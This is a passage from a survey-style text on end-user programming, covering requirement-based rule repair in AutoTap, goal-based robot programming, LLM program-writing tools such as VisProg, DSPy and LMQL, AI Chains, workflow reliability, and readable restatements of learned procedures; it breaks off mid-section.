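- "closed" is true at every moment when the window is closed.
- The arrow means "if … then". The part in brackets is false only when it is raining and the window is not closed.
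- G stands for "globally", and means that the part in brackets must be true at every moment from now on.

At 3:40 pm "rain" is true and "closed" is false, so the two rules violate the requirement. An equivalent formula is ¬F(rain ∧ open), where ¬ means "not", F means "at some moment in the future" and ∧ means "and". In words, it must never rain while the window is open.

### How AutoTap repairs the rules

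Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) built *AutoTap*, a system that produces rules from users' requirements for how their devices should behave. To learn what people want, they asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten statements each about how their devices should always or never behave. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven templates, such as "[state] should always be active while [state]". Users choose a template and fill it in from drop-down lists, and the system translates the result into temporal logic.

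AutoTap then builds a model of the devices and their rules. For the rain and the window alone, there are four situations: dry or raining, with the window open or closed. The model also records which changes the system can cause, such as closing the window, and which it cannot, such as stopping the rain.

Next, AutoTap combines this model with the opposite of the requirement. The result is a Büchi automaton, a diagram of situations and the steps between them that can describe endless histories. It accepts exactly those that violate the requirement. Once the window has been open in the rain, nothing later can undo the violation, so the diagram has a part that a history can enter but never leave. AutoTap looks for every step into this part. With no rules in place, there are two such steps, and AutoTap writes a rule for each.

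| Situation before | Step that breaks the requirement | Rule that AutoTap adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, window open | It begins to rain | If it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window |
| Raining, window closed | The window opens | If the window opens while it is raining, close the window |

The window can still be open in the rain for a moment before it closes. AutoTap allows such brief states because a rule can only react after its trigger occurs.

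If an existing rule causes the violation, AutoTap narrows that rule instead of adding one that immediately reverses its effect. In the bedroom, it would change the heat rule to "if the bedroom gets warmer than 25 degrees while it is not raining, open the window". It would also add a rule for when someone opens the window by hand while it is raining.

A rule that kept the window shut all year would satisfy the formula too. AutoTap avoids such solutions by changing only the steps that lead to a violation, so the window can still open on dry days.

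### Do people state requirements better than rules?

Zhang and colleagues assigned 78 people to either AutoTap's requirement templates or an ordinary rule interface, and gave each person seven of 14 tasks. A larger share of the template group got the answer right on every task, but the difference was statistically significant for only five.

The gain came mainly from tasks that needed several rules. In one, a robot vacuum kept getting caught in the drawstring of an open curtain. A complete solution needs two rules, such as one that closes the curtain when the vacuum starts and one that stops the vacuum when the curtain opens. Fewer than 5 percent of the rule group wrote both, while more than 55 percent of the template group stated the single requirement correctly. When one rule was enough, as in keeping a room from overheating, the groups did about equally well. The 14 tasks came from statements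 people had phrased as requirements, so they probably favour the templates.

Users also make mistakes when they write requirements. In the vacuum task, a common one was to choose "should always occur together" for the open curtain and the running vacuum, which starts the vacuum every time someone opens the curtain. In a survey summarised in the National Science Foundation's repository, 447 people wrote requirements of this kind. The share who wrote a suitable one ranged from zero in some scenarios to more than 90 percent in others.

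AutoTap itself rarely failed in these tests. It produced rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct requirements that participants had written. The remaining set required an oven door to close and lock at the same time, but AutoTap could use only one action per violation. It also repaired 23 of 25 programs that researchers had seeded with random errors. In the other two, a rule reacted to a temperature above 80 degrees Fahrenheit by setting the thermostat to 81, which triggered the rule again. AutoTap treated each repetition as a temporary state, so it detected no error.

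If two requirements contradict each other, AutoTap reports that no rules can satisfy both. It assumes that actions succeed immediately, so its guarantee does not cover a jammed window. A requirement can also leave open which device should change. Someone who opens the curtain while the vacuum is running probably wants light. A rule that closes the curtain again would satisfy the requirement but annoy her. Zhang and colleagues let users choose among the valid solutions, or let the system pick one at random on the grounds that all of them satisfy the user's wishes. Letting users choose seems better, because valid solutions can differ in ways that matter to them, as with the curtain.

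### Stating the goal and letting the robot plan

Requirements rule out bad situations. Users can also write goals, which describe the situation they want and leave the machine to plan how to reach it. For example, a user who wants a robot to tidy up a toy could give it only the goal "the toy is in the playroom".

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach using Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe a planning problem. Such a description contains the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for reaching certain states. The planner looks for the policy, or choice of action in every state, with the highest expected value of

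r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward after t steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Users gave each goal a low, medium or high priority, which the system converted into a reward of 1, 3 or 5. With γ = 0.92, the value used in the researchers' speed tests, a high-priority reward is worth 5 × 0.92³ ≈ 3.9 after three steps and 2.2 after ten, so the planner tends to choose shorter routes.

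One study compared four ways of programming a simulated robot in a four-room home, all using blocks that users dragged together on the screen. In the sequential version, users listed the steps in order, with loops and conditions if needed. In the trigger-action version, they wrote trigger-action rules. In the full decision-process version, they selected the goals and the relevant states and actions. In the goals-only version, they selected only the goals, and the system filled in the states and actions.

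The study had 409 participants, about a third of whom had some programming experience. Each participant used one of the four versions for three of ten tasks, such as delivering coffee to a person in an unknown room or staying out of the way of someone walking around the house. A program counted as correct only if it worked in every test run, including runs with different starting positions.

| Version | Correct programs | Average number of blocks | Frequent errors among people with faulty programs |
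|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps | 72% | 6.2 | Missing a possible situation (48%), no loop (37%) |
| Trigger-action rules | 68% | 10.2 | Missing a possible situation (45%), conflicting rules (33%) |
| Full decision process | 51% | 8.7 | Leaving out states or actions (49%), listing steps as goals (38%) |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 | Missing a possible situation (46%), listing steps as goals (34%) |

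The full decision process did significantly worse than the other three. Goals alone did significantly worse than sequential steps, but not significantly worse than trigger-action rules. Programs written as goals were very short but took no less time to write, as people in all four groups averaged about five minutes per task. Finding the right goal evidently took as much thought as writing a longer list of steps.

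Part of the difficulty was that the robot perceived only the room it was in and did not remember the others. To have it clear the toys out of the kitchen, a user had to describe what the robot would see at the end, namely that it was in the kitchen and there was no toy in the room. One in five people with a faulty goals-only program got this kind of goal wrong. Users would not face this obstacle with a robot that remembered the whole house, so the 60 percent may underestimate how well goals can work.

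Ayalew and colleagues argue that goals work especially well when there are many possibilities to cover, and report that people using goals did better than those writing rules at finding a toy in an unknown room. However, the study's *Supplementary Material* lists no significant difference between the groups on that task. It also shows that people using goals did worse than both the sequential group and the rule group at moving three pieces of mail off the porch. The argument for goals therefore depends more on short programs than on better results.

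According to the supplement, the most frequent error in three of the four versions was overlooking a possible situation. In one task, either mail or coffee would be on the porch, and several people wrote a program that handled only one of them. A planner can work out how to reach a goal, but it won't move the coffee if the user mentioned only mail.

### Robot programs made on the spot

People who want a robot's help with a chore may not want to build a program from blocks first. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming*, Stegner, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how 21 people used Tabula, a tablet program their research group had built for such situations. The user speaks a command and draws a path on a floor plan, and Tabula infers the missing details. If she says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a line from the garage to the kitchen, Tabula infers that the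 robot must first pick up the groceries in the garage, and that they belong in the kitchen cabinet.

After 26 minutes of training videos, the participants programmed three set scenarios for a party and one of their own. They gave Tabula an average usability score of 69.9 out of 100, which the researchers rate as good. But eleven would have preferred to give instructions step by step, using speech and drawing in any order. One wanted to send the robot to the garage, tell it to take the groceries, and then draw the route to the kitchen. This fits the results of Ayalew and colleagues, in which sequential programs were most often correct and many users wrote out steps even when they only had to state a goal.

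Eleven participants welcomed Tabula's guesses as common sense or a saving of effort, while thirteen felt that they lost control over what the robot would do. Four people held both views. Of the seven participants who knew no programming language, only one appreciated the guesses. Seven people are too few to show that beginners in general dislike such help, but their responses give designers little reason to assume that beginners want more of it. The study used no physical robot, so participants never saw a robot act on a wrong guess, for example by putting groceries in the wrong place.

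### Rules that a language model writes

In 2015 and 2016, researchers were training software to translate descriptions into if-then rules. A language model can now write such rules from a request in ordinary words, as in Ply, a system by Aveni and colleagues. A home voice assistant can do the same.

The model interprets the request once, when it writes the rule, and ordinary software runs the rule from then on. With a skill file, an agent's model interprets the instructions again on each run. If the model misunderstands the request when writing the rule, the mistake will affect every run, but the user can find it by reading a short rule instead of having to notice it when the rule runs.

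The model still has to handle the cases that people get wrong. "Turn on the heating when it's cold outside" doesn't specify whether the heating should go off when it warms up. The model can add that rule by default, since most people would want it, or prompt the user to choose. "Keep the bedroom window shut when it rains" is harder, because the obvious translation, "if it begins to rain, close the window", is the same incomplete rule that a person might write. The user studies above measured errors in rules that people wrote, so their error rates don't show how often a model makes this mistake.

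Zhang and colleagues see translation from ordinary language as a complement to their method. A language model could translate the home owner's request into a requirement, "the window should always be closed while it is raining", and she could approve it before AutoTap derives the rules. She would then check one sentence instead of several rules. AutoTap's guarantee would cover only the step from requirement to rules, so it would not protect her if she approved the wrong requirement. She can test the finished rules by opening the window by hand while it is raining. AutoTap's rules close it again, whereas the obvious rule alone leaves it open.

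## Languages for joining AI components

A trigger-action rule can run when a door opens because a sensor reports it, but a rule for scanned invoices above 1,000 euros needs a trained model to read each scan first. Hager, Bryant and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science*, called for higher-level languages that would let people join such models into one program, with components for tasks such as vision, speech recognition and natural language understanding.

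The white paper covers all of computing, from chips to security, and discusses programming languages only briefly. It names "engineers and scientists" as the people who would use the new languages to build and debug programs. Researchers have since built several languages of this kind, which differ in how much they leave to a language model.

### A model that writes the program

In VisProg, which Gupta and Kembhavi presented in 2022, the user types a request and a language model writes a short program that calls other models. Suppose the clerk types "Enter this invoice, but ask my manager first if it is above 1,000 euros". A system of this type might write:

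```
text  = read_scan(invoice)
total = find_total(text)
if total > 1000:
    wait_for_approval(invoice, total)
add_row(text, total)
```

Here `read_scan` and `find_total` are AI components, and the comparison is ordinary code. The language model needs only the request and a list of available functions, so it can write the program without seeing the invoice.

VisProg's programs were plain lists of calls, modelled on a few examples in the prompt. ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) had a model answer questions about pictures by writing ordinary Python, with branches and loops. Code as Policies (Liang and colleagues, 2022) had a model write Python to control robots, using functions that find objects and move an arm. These systems' scores are out of date, since they used models from the GPT-3 generation. The method is now routine. For example, an agent uses it when it writes a script to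 sort a folder of files.

The clerk gets a program without writing one, but she may not be able to tell whether it is right. If the model had written `total >= 1000`, the program would behave differently only for an invoice of exactly 1,000 euros.

### An optimiser that writes the prompts

With DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, a programmer declares what goes into a component and what should come out:

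```
read_invoice = dspy.Predict(
    "invoice_text -> date, supplier, total: float")
```

DSPy turns this declaration into a prompt for a language model. The programmer can then supply a metric, a function that scores each answer, and examples with the correct results. An optimiser uses both to search for a better prompt.

GEPA, an optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to improve a program's prompts from written feedback. It runs the program on some examples, then gives the model a record of the runs with feedback and asks for a better instruction. If the program returned 1,120 euros for a 1,400-euro invoice, the feedback might be "1,120 is the amount before tax", and the new instruction might be "Report the total including tax". GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one example, so a prompt that works well on one supplier's unusual invoices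 can be kept even if its average score is lower. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, GEPA did better on average than a reinforcement-learning method, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

Hager and colleagues described machine learning as a new conception of programming, in which people create a framework and training derives the program. DSPy applies this idea to prompts. Like Flash Fill, it can fail on cases its examples don't cover. If none of the examples is a credit note, handling credit notes correctly does not raise a prompt's score.

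### A language that restricts the answer

LMQL, which Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev presented in 2022, lets a programmer limit what the model may write. A slightly simplified program looks like this:

```
argmax
    "Invoice: {invoice_text}"
    "Does the total include tax? [ANSWER]"
from "name of the model"
where ANSWER in ["yes", "no"]
```

The text in quotation marks after `argmax` is the prompt, and the model fills the gap called ANSWER. LMQL enforces the last line by constrained decoding. Before each token, it works out the set A of tokens that can still lead to a permitted answer. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

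P′(t) = P(t) / (sum of P(u) over all u in A), for every t in A

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Suppose the invoice doesn't mention tax. Without the restriction, the model would give "unclear" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.06 and "no" 0.04. If each answer is a single token, restricting the model to "yes" or "no" raises "yes" to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 and "no" to 0.40. The command `argmax` selects the more probable answer, so the program receives "yes" with no sign that "unclear" was far more probable. The programmer can avoid this by adding "unclear" to the list and sending invoices that get that answer to a person.

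DSPy and LMQL assume a user who can write code. AgentSPEX, a more recent language for specifying agents, is designed to be easier to read. *AgentSPEX* (2026) reports a study in which 23 participants compared two workflows with the same behaviour, one in AgentSPEX and one in LangGraph, a programming framework. They generally found AgentSPEX more readable, and one description was "accessible to non-coders", but they were less confident that it could handle complex workflows. The participants were judging workflows the researchers had supplied, so their opinions are weak evidence that someone who can't code could write one.

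### AI Chains and its users

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) tested a visual notation on people who were not machine-learning specialists. A chain divides a task into steps. Each step is a separate run of the same language model, and its output becomes input for the next. Wu and colleagues defined eight kinds of step after reviewing 73 demonstrations of language models. One sorts inputs into categories. Three produce new material, by answering a factual question, writing a text or listing ideas. The other four extract information, rewrite a text, split it into points, or combine several points into one text.

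The chain appears as a flow chart. Users can click on a step to change its prompt or result, and they can rearrange the chart.

Twenty people from a large software company took part in the study, including designers, linguists, data analysts and software engineers. Half had never written a prompt. Each participant did one task twice with the same model, once using a chain the researchers had prepared and once using a plain text box. Some turned blunt criticism of a presentation into a friendly review with suggestions, and the others made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

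Two raters who did not know which interface had produced each result preferred the chain's result 85 and 80 percent of the time. Participants rated their control over the system 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 with the text box. They took about two minutes longer with the chain, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the text box, they more often reran the same prompt hoping for a better answer (51 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent with the chain). Five of them also drifted away from the task, including one who tried to get the model to continue a story about a suspicious man.

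The improvement in quality probably no longer holds, since a current model could do either task well in one run. It also partly reflects how well the researchers designed the chains. When Wu and colleagues invited changes to the design, 15 of the 20 participants suggested one and 11 got a change of their own to work. Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn than the text box, and four were unsure how a change to one step would affect the final result. The study left open how to help people build a chain from scratch.

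Users can also find the step that went wrong, a benefit that depends less on the model. Participants inspected and corrected the results of single steps, which Wu and colleagues compare to "unit tests", the small tests programmers write for one part of a program. A clerk who sees a wrong amount in her spreadsheet could do the same by checking the text from the scan, then the total that the next step found in it.

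### Six steps at 95 percent

Suppose the clerk builds her invoice job as a chain in which a model performs all six steps:

1. Decide whether the message contains an invoice.
2. Turn the scan into text.
3. Find the date, the supplier and the total.
4. Match the supplier to a name in her list.
5. Decide whether the total is above 1,000 euros, and if so get the manager's approval.
6. Add the row.

If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

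0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About 26 of every 100 invoices would go wrong at some step. The simplest improvement is to use fewer models. Ordinary software can compare two numbers and add a row with practically no errors, which leaves four uncertain steps and raises the share of invoices processed correctly to 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

She can also add a check after each of these four steps and repeat the step if the check finds an error. Assuming that the check never rejects a correct result, each step then succeeds with probability

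s = p + (1 − p) × c × r

Here p is the chance that the step succeeds the first time, c is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the chance that the second attempt succeeds. If the check catches 80 percent of errors and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, s = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988. All four steps then succeed about 95 percent of the time.

This calculation treats errors as independent, but a blurred scan makes errors likely at several steps at once. Such clustering can raise the share of invoices processed correctly. If each of the original six steps fails on the same five invoices out of 100, 95 come out right. If each step still fails on five but no invoice has more than one error, 30 are wrong and 70 come out right. The true figure therefore lies between 70 and 95 percent, however the errors are related.

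This connection weakens checks more. A second attempt at reading a blurred scan will often fail too, and a model that checks its own work may repeat its misreading. If the check catches only 30 percent of errors and only 30 percent of second attempts succeed, s falls to 0.9545. The four checks then raise the chain's success rate only from 81 to 83 percent.

An early error can also go unnoticed even when every later step works correctly. If the scan reader drops a zero from 1,400, the next step finds a total of 140, the comparison puts it below 1,000, and the manager never hears about the invoice. A check based on different evidence could catch this. The invoice lists 1,120 euros before tax and 280 euros of tax, which don't add up to 140.

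The checks in real workflows vary in strength. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes a published workflow that tracks invoice payments. The workflow turns an uploaded invoice into text, and Claude extracts the details. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Unclear cases go to a person. But the automatic checks do not compare the extracted details with the original invoice, so a wrong but plausible amount could pass all of them.

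### Visual builders in 2025 and 2026

That workflow runs on n8n, a platform where users connect boxes, called nodes, in a visual editor. Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. In 26.5 percent of them, a model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message, with no check or other control step in between. In another 41.8 percent, the output passed through some logic first, such as a condition or a format check. Only 2.8 percent had a step for human approval before an outside action. The researchers could trace error handling to a model's output in 684 workflows, or 11 percent.

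These figures describe the workflows' designs, not their performance. Many public workflows are probably examples or templates, and a company that adopts one may add its own approval step. The researchers also counted human control only where it was explicit, so they may have missed some cases. The files also do not show how much programming their makers knew.

Google and OpenAI both offered visual builders in 2025 and closed them in November 2026. Google's Opal was meant for people who don't code. According to Google's *Introducing Opal*, users described an app in words and Opal drew it as a workflow of prompts, model calls and tools. They could then edit the workflow directly or describe the change they wanted. Two months after the launch, Google extended Opal to 15 more countries and reported a surge of sophisticated apps (*Expanding access to Opal, our no-code AI mini-app builder*), though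 this was an impression rather than a measurement. In December 2025 Google added Opal to its Gemini web app, with a new view that showed prompts as a list of steps. Li (2025), in *Build interactive mini apps with Opal in the Gemini app*, presented this view as easier to understand.

OpenAI advertised Agent Builder, a visual canvas for agent workflows, to developers and enterprises, according to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry. Eight months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, according to its *Deprecations* page. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had used it for several clients objected that running the software independently would make the work uneconomic.

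| | Opal | Agent Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | July 2025 | 6 October 2025 |
| Shut down | 17 November 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Intended users | People who do not code | Developers and enterprises |
| Replacement | Skills in Gemini | Workspace agents in ChatGPT, or code |

Opal's users still have their prompts in Google Drive, but their apps no longer run. Google's *Frequently asked questions* page says an Opal app does not translate directly into a skill because it could chain several prompts, web searches and image or video steps. Users have to copy out the prompts and rebuild their apps themselves.

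Other visual builders still in use include n8n and Dify. *CHATDIFY* (2026) describes setting up a Dify workflow by hand as slow, error-prone and daunting for people without a technical background. Users must configure every node, and a mistake in one can break all the nodes after it.

There is little evidence about how well beginners manage with such tools. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) separates workflow platforms for trained end users from the visual builders attached to AI programming frameworks, which are for developers. The user study in *FlowForge* (2025) compared two visual tools, but all its participants already knew about multi-agent workflows. The participants in the *AI Chains* study are closer to the clerk, although they worked for a software company and used a 2021 model.

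### Do end users still need a formal notation?

The replacements for Opal and Agent Builder let users work with written instructions instead of diagrams. To create a workspace agent, the user describes a workflow her team does often and ChatGPT helps turn it into an agent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*. This is relevant to an old dispute about whether people can program well in ordinary language.

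In a note from the late 1970s, *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in ordinary language. He said formal notation rules out many kinds of nonsense that people write in ordinary language without noticing, so giving it up would make work harder for both the person and the machine. He believed that Greek mathematics stagnated because the Greeks worked in words and pictures, and that mathematics advanced once people had symbols.

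The clerk's rule supports him only in part. The comparison `total > 1000` is exact, but it doesn't settle whether `total` includes tax.

Matt Welsh takes nearly the opposite view in *The End of Programming* (2023), predicting that trained AI systems will replace most conventional programs. In *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023), Sarkar assumes that generative AI will greatly widen what non-programmers can automate, then gives eight reasons why code might still be useful to them.

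Several of these reasons arise because models get programs wrong. Code can help people understand a program, find its errors and decide whether to trust it. In one of Sarkar's examples, someone asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The model wrote code that counted the games where "Host City" was New Orleans, which gave the number played there, not the number the team had won. A person who couldn't have written this code might still notice the words "Host City", but she couldn't detect the error from the number alone.

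Code also gives the user direct control over what the computer does and a sense of agency. Knowing a formal language helps her recognise which tasks a computer could automate. Sarkar's last reason is that prompts may only seem informal, because writing good ones still takes skill.

Sarkar does not expect all of these reasons to last. Better models will make fewer mistakes, although people may then ask for harder things. Detailed prompts can provide some of the control that code does, and a model could suggest tasks to automate. He considers trust a more lasting reason. A spreadsheet user trusts the SUM function because it follows a fixed procedure that a known company has checked, and a more capable model does not by itself offer that assurance. He also suggests that the language of prompts may become more precise, as legal and scientific language did. That would answer Dijkstra's complaint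 about vagueness, but legal language takes years to learn, so it would be a poor solution for the clerk.

Many end users don't need a perfect program, which is a further argument against requiring formal notation. Sarkar cites research showing that they often accept an incomplete program and correct the rest by hand. This works well for tidying a list once but badly for an approval rule, because a missed approval doesn't show in the spreadsheet.

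Some systems combine the two approaches. The system in *CHATDIFY* turns a description in ordinary language into a complete Dify workflow, much as Opal drew workflows from descriptions. The software runs this formal version, but the user does not have to write it.

Agent Builder's closure shows what can happen when the formal version of a workflow disappears. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder* told customers that migration would not convert their workflow graph or guarantee unchanged behaviour. After the shutdown, the guide still warned that workflows with "strong determinism at their core" may not transfer faithfully to a workspace agent. For example, a branch that checks the clerk's limit would become an instruction for the agent to interpret. OpenAI also lets customers continue with exported code, which can preserve the branch exactly, but someone has to be able to run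 and maintain that code.

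## Reading back what was learned and correcting it

A clerk who exports her workflow as code keeps the 1,000-euro branch exactly, but she can check that branch only if she can read it. Correct results don't prove that the program is right, since SMARTedit made sixteen correct edits with a wrong program. McDaniel called machine learning temperamental and, to the untrained user, mysterious. If the clerk can see the procedure in some form, she can notice a missing step before it causes a problem and correct it without recording the whole task again.

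### Lau's three systems

Tessa Lau worked on the demonstration systems SMARTedit and, later at IBM, Sheepdog and CoScripter. In *Why Programming-By-Demonstration Systems Fail*, Lau (2009) drew lessons from all three. She observed that programming-by-demonstration systems had led to many publications but that none had come into wide use, and she considered usability a critical barrier.

Sheepdog learned technical-support procedures from recordings of experts at work, but the system administrators who were supposed to use it could not inspect what it had learned. They feared that a system that was right 99 percent of the time might do something destructive in the remaining 1 percent. Their fear was reasonable, because if each run has a 1 percent chance of a destructive error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the administrators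 had been able to read the procedure, they might have found a dangerous step beforehand, but they could only accept or reject it as a whole.

CoScripter stored a recorded web task as lines of near-English, such as `click the "Save" button`, which users could read and correct by typing. Yet Lau reports that a script could go wrong and still report success. Suppose a website moves its "Save" button to another page, and the software clicks a different button with a similar label and carries on from the wrong page. If the software also finds something to act on for each later line, the script reaches its end without any visible failure. The text is correct, but the software has matched it to the page incorrectly.

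These are a designer's lessons from her own systems, and she did not compare readable and unreadable versions of the same tool. CoScripter was also among the systems that had not caught on, so readability was evidently not enough. It is not always necessary either, since Flash Fill later reached millions of people without showing them a program. That probably worked because spreadsheet users see every result at once and can undo it. The case for a readable procedure is strongest where actions are hard to reverse or where the results look right even when the procedure is wrong.

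### What each view leaves out

A system can show the clerk her invoice procedure in at least four ways, and each would let a different error through.

| Form | What the clerk might see | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Readable script | `if total > 1000, ask the manager` | How the software finds the total on a given invoice |
| Diagram | A box "Large invoice?" with two arrows leading out of it | The exact condition, unless she opens the box |
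| Restatement in ordinary language | "Enter each invoice and get approval for large ones" | The limit, and any difference between the sentence and the program |
| Trial run | A 340-euro invoice appearing in the spreadsheet | Every branch that the run does not take |

Trial runs are the easiest to follow, but they can be the most misleading because they can miss rare cases. If one invoice in twenty is above 1,000 euros, trial runs on three randomly chosen invoices have only a 14 percent chance of including one.

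*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, Rajca and colleagues, 2025) combined a diagram with trial runs. The 20 participants were competitive soccer players who did not program. Each wore a mixed-reality headset, played through a tactic with virtual teammates and opponents, and explained the reasons aloud. A model that processes images and text wrote a program from two such recordings. The participant then saw a flow chart of the program's decisions and watched three simulated runs in which an avatar carried out the tactic and explained each move. Participants never saw code. They corrected the program by clicking on a box, an arrow or a spot on the field and describing the change.

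The researchers measured the result in two ways. For correctness, participants scored the three runs against a list of criteria. Because three runs might miss a branch, participants also sketched the flow chart they had wanted, and the researchers calculated

completeness = (boxes and arrows in both charts) / (boxes and arrows in the participant's sketch) × 100

Suppose the clerk's sketch has four boxes and four arrows, and the system's chart lacks the box "ask the manager" and the two arrows attached to it. Five of the eight elements match, so the score is 62.5 percent. An extra box, such as one that e-mails every supplier, would not lower the score.

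| | Average before feedback | Average gain after feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 76.6% | 16.7 points (12 people) | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 70.3% | 6.9 points (18 people) | 0.10 |

The gains exclude participants whose programs scored 100 percent both times. Most participants gave feedback only once, because time was short. The improvement in the charts was statistically significant but the improvement in the avatar's behaviour was not, so the study gives stronger evidence that people can correct a chart than that correcting it changes what the avatar does. Participants also drew their sketches after seeing the system's charts, so the charts may have influenced what they remembered wanting.

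All 20 participants found the narrated runs generally easy to follow. Sixteen said the same of the flow chart, while the other four had trouble with it, such as telling boxes from arrows. But being able to follow the program did not always help them find the fault. In four cases, the avatar stopped to wait for a condition that never came true, and the system did not show which condition it was. Two people asked for curved running paths, which the program's language could not express. Another participant ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", which the model processed as an instruction, cutting the program short.

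The quality of the explanation mattered even before any feedback. Ten participants' initial programs scored above 80 percent on at least one measure. Nine of the ten had stated the purpose of their actions, and seven had described what to do if things turned out differently. Of the seven participants whose programs scored below 50 percent, three had given no reasons and four had not considered other outcomes. This is similar to the example of the clerk's small invoice, and it suggests that much of the correcting could happen earlier if the system detected what the user had left out.

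### A question or a restatement

*End User Programing of Intelligent Agents Using Demonstrations and Natural Language Instructions* (Li, 2019) summarises a line of work that combines demonstrations with natural language instructions, partly to work out what a user means. The first system, SUGILITE, learned tasks on an Android phone. If a user said "order a cappuccino" and then demonstrated the order in a coffee shop's app, SUGILITE matched "cappuccino" to the menu item she tapped. It could then treat the drink as variable and offer the other menu items as alternatives. When several descriptions fitted an item, such as its label or its position in a list, SUGILITE could ask the user which one she meant.

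Its successor, PUMICE, asks users to explain concepts it has no definition for. Suppose a user says, "If it's hot, order an iced cappuccino." PUMICE has no definition of "hot", so it asks how to tell whether it is hot. The user answers that it is hot when the temperature is above 85 degrees Fahrenheit. PUMICE then asks where to find the temperature, and she opens a weather app and points to the number. PUMICE keeps asking until every concept is defined by a value it can read from a screen. *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019), which presents PUMICE, reports that unknown, ambiguous or vague concepts were common in the commands people gave in a preliminary study.

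With the same method, PUMICE would respond to the clerk's instruction "ask my manager about large invoices" by asking what "large" means and then where to find the amount. If she pointed to the right line, that would also settle whether the total includes tax. But PUMICE can ask only about unfamiliar words in her instructions, so it would not ask about approval if she recorded a small invoice and never mentioned it. A current language model may fill in a limit without asking, because it can already interpret "large" to some extent.

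Kim and colleagues propose a system that asks questions about the demonstration instead, such as whether a player moved left to create space or in reaction to a teammate, but they did not build it. In an office, such a system might ask, "You entered this invoice without writing to anyone. Is that always right?" The answer would reveal the clerk's rule, but answering questions about every step would take longer than making the recording.

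Alternatively, a system can guess first and restate its guess in words the user can edit. *"What It Wants Me To Say"* (Michael Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this approach grounded abstraction matching. The user types a question about a spreadsheet, and a language model writes Python code to answer it. The system then translates the code into plain, consistently worded steps. For "Which suppliers cost us most?", these might be "group the rows by supplier", "add up the amounts" and "sort from highest to lowest". The user can change a step and run the request again, or reuse the step's wording in the next question.

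The restatement is generated from the code, so it shows mistakes that a paraphrase of her question would hide. If the model had counted invoices instead of adding up amounts, the second step would be "count the rows", and she could see the mistake without knowing Python.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 24 people, comparing it with general advice on how to phrase a request. People who saw the restatements better understood what the model could do and what wording it needed. The study used an early code-writing model, and current models accept much looser phrasing, so learning the right wording matters less now. The restatements are still useful for checking, but only if the user compares them with what she wanted.

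### Settings that show what changed

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* tests a different kind of restatement, in which the result of a request appears in a program's ordinary controls. Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended cartokit, a tool for making interactive maps by direct manipulation, which means using menus, sliders and buttons. Each change made this way is one of a fixed set of edit types, and cartokit updates both the map and the underlying JavaScript. In the extended version, a language model translates a typed request into a sequence of the same types of edits. The user can see these edits in the menus, undo them one at a time, or correct one by hand.

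Eighteen people who worked with map data, most of them data journalists, tried to reproduce a published newspaper map with each of three tools. Half were expert programmers, and half had little or no experience with JavaScript.

| Tool | Completed the map | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Menus only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s |
| Menus and typed requests | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s |
| GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, typed requests only | 9 of 18 | More than 30 min |

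With both methods available, participants made only 181 of their 2,946 edits (6.14 percent) by typed request. They typed mainly to avoid repetition, for example to give a second layer the style they had already given the first. Many gave up on typing after one or two failures.

The menus also helped them understand what the model had done. One near-novice asked for data to be grouped "by increments of 0.25". The map changed, but the settings showed that the model had chosen a method called "Equal Interval" without applying the increments. However, an expert programmer asked for a map coloured by one party's lead and got one coloured by total votes. The programmer did not notice the error because the map looked plausible, although the correct column name was available in a menu.

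Part of this result is out of date. Copilot was current when the sessions began in August 2025, but in July 2026 the researchers gave the task descriptions to Claude Code, a coding agent, and it completed two of the three maps without help. All 18 participants were also used to mapping or drawing software, which favours menus, so the low share of typed edits is weak evidence of what an office worker would choose. The overlooked column is more instructive, because a plausible map is just as hard to doubt when a better model makes such errors less often.

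### Performing well without being able to predict

A user may not need a correct view of a system to control it. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of people steered an agent they could not inspect, which moved a cart from side to side to keep a pole balanced on it. One player could move and resize two circles that influenced the cart, but nobody told the pair what the circles did. The other player could see which side of the screen the cart had to reach next.

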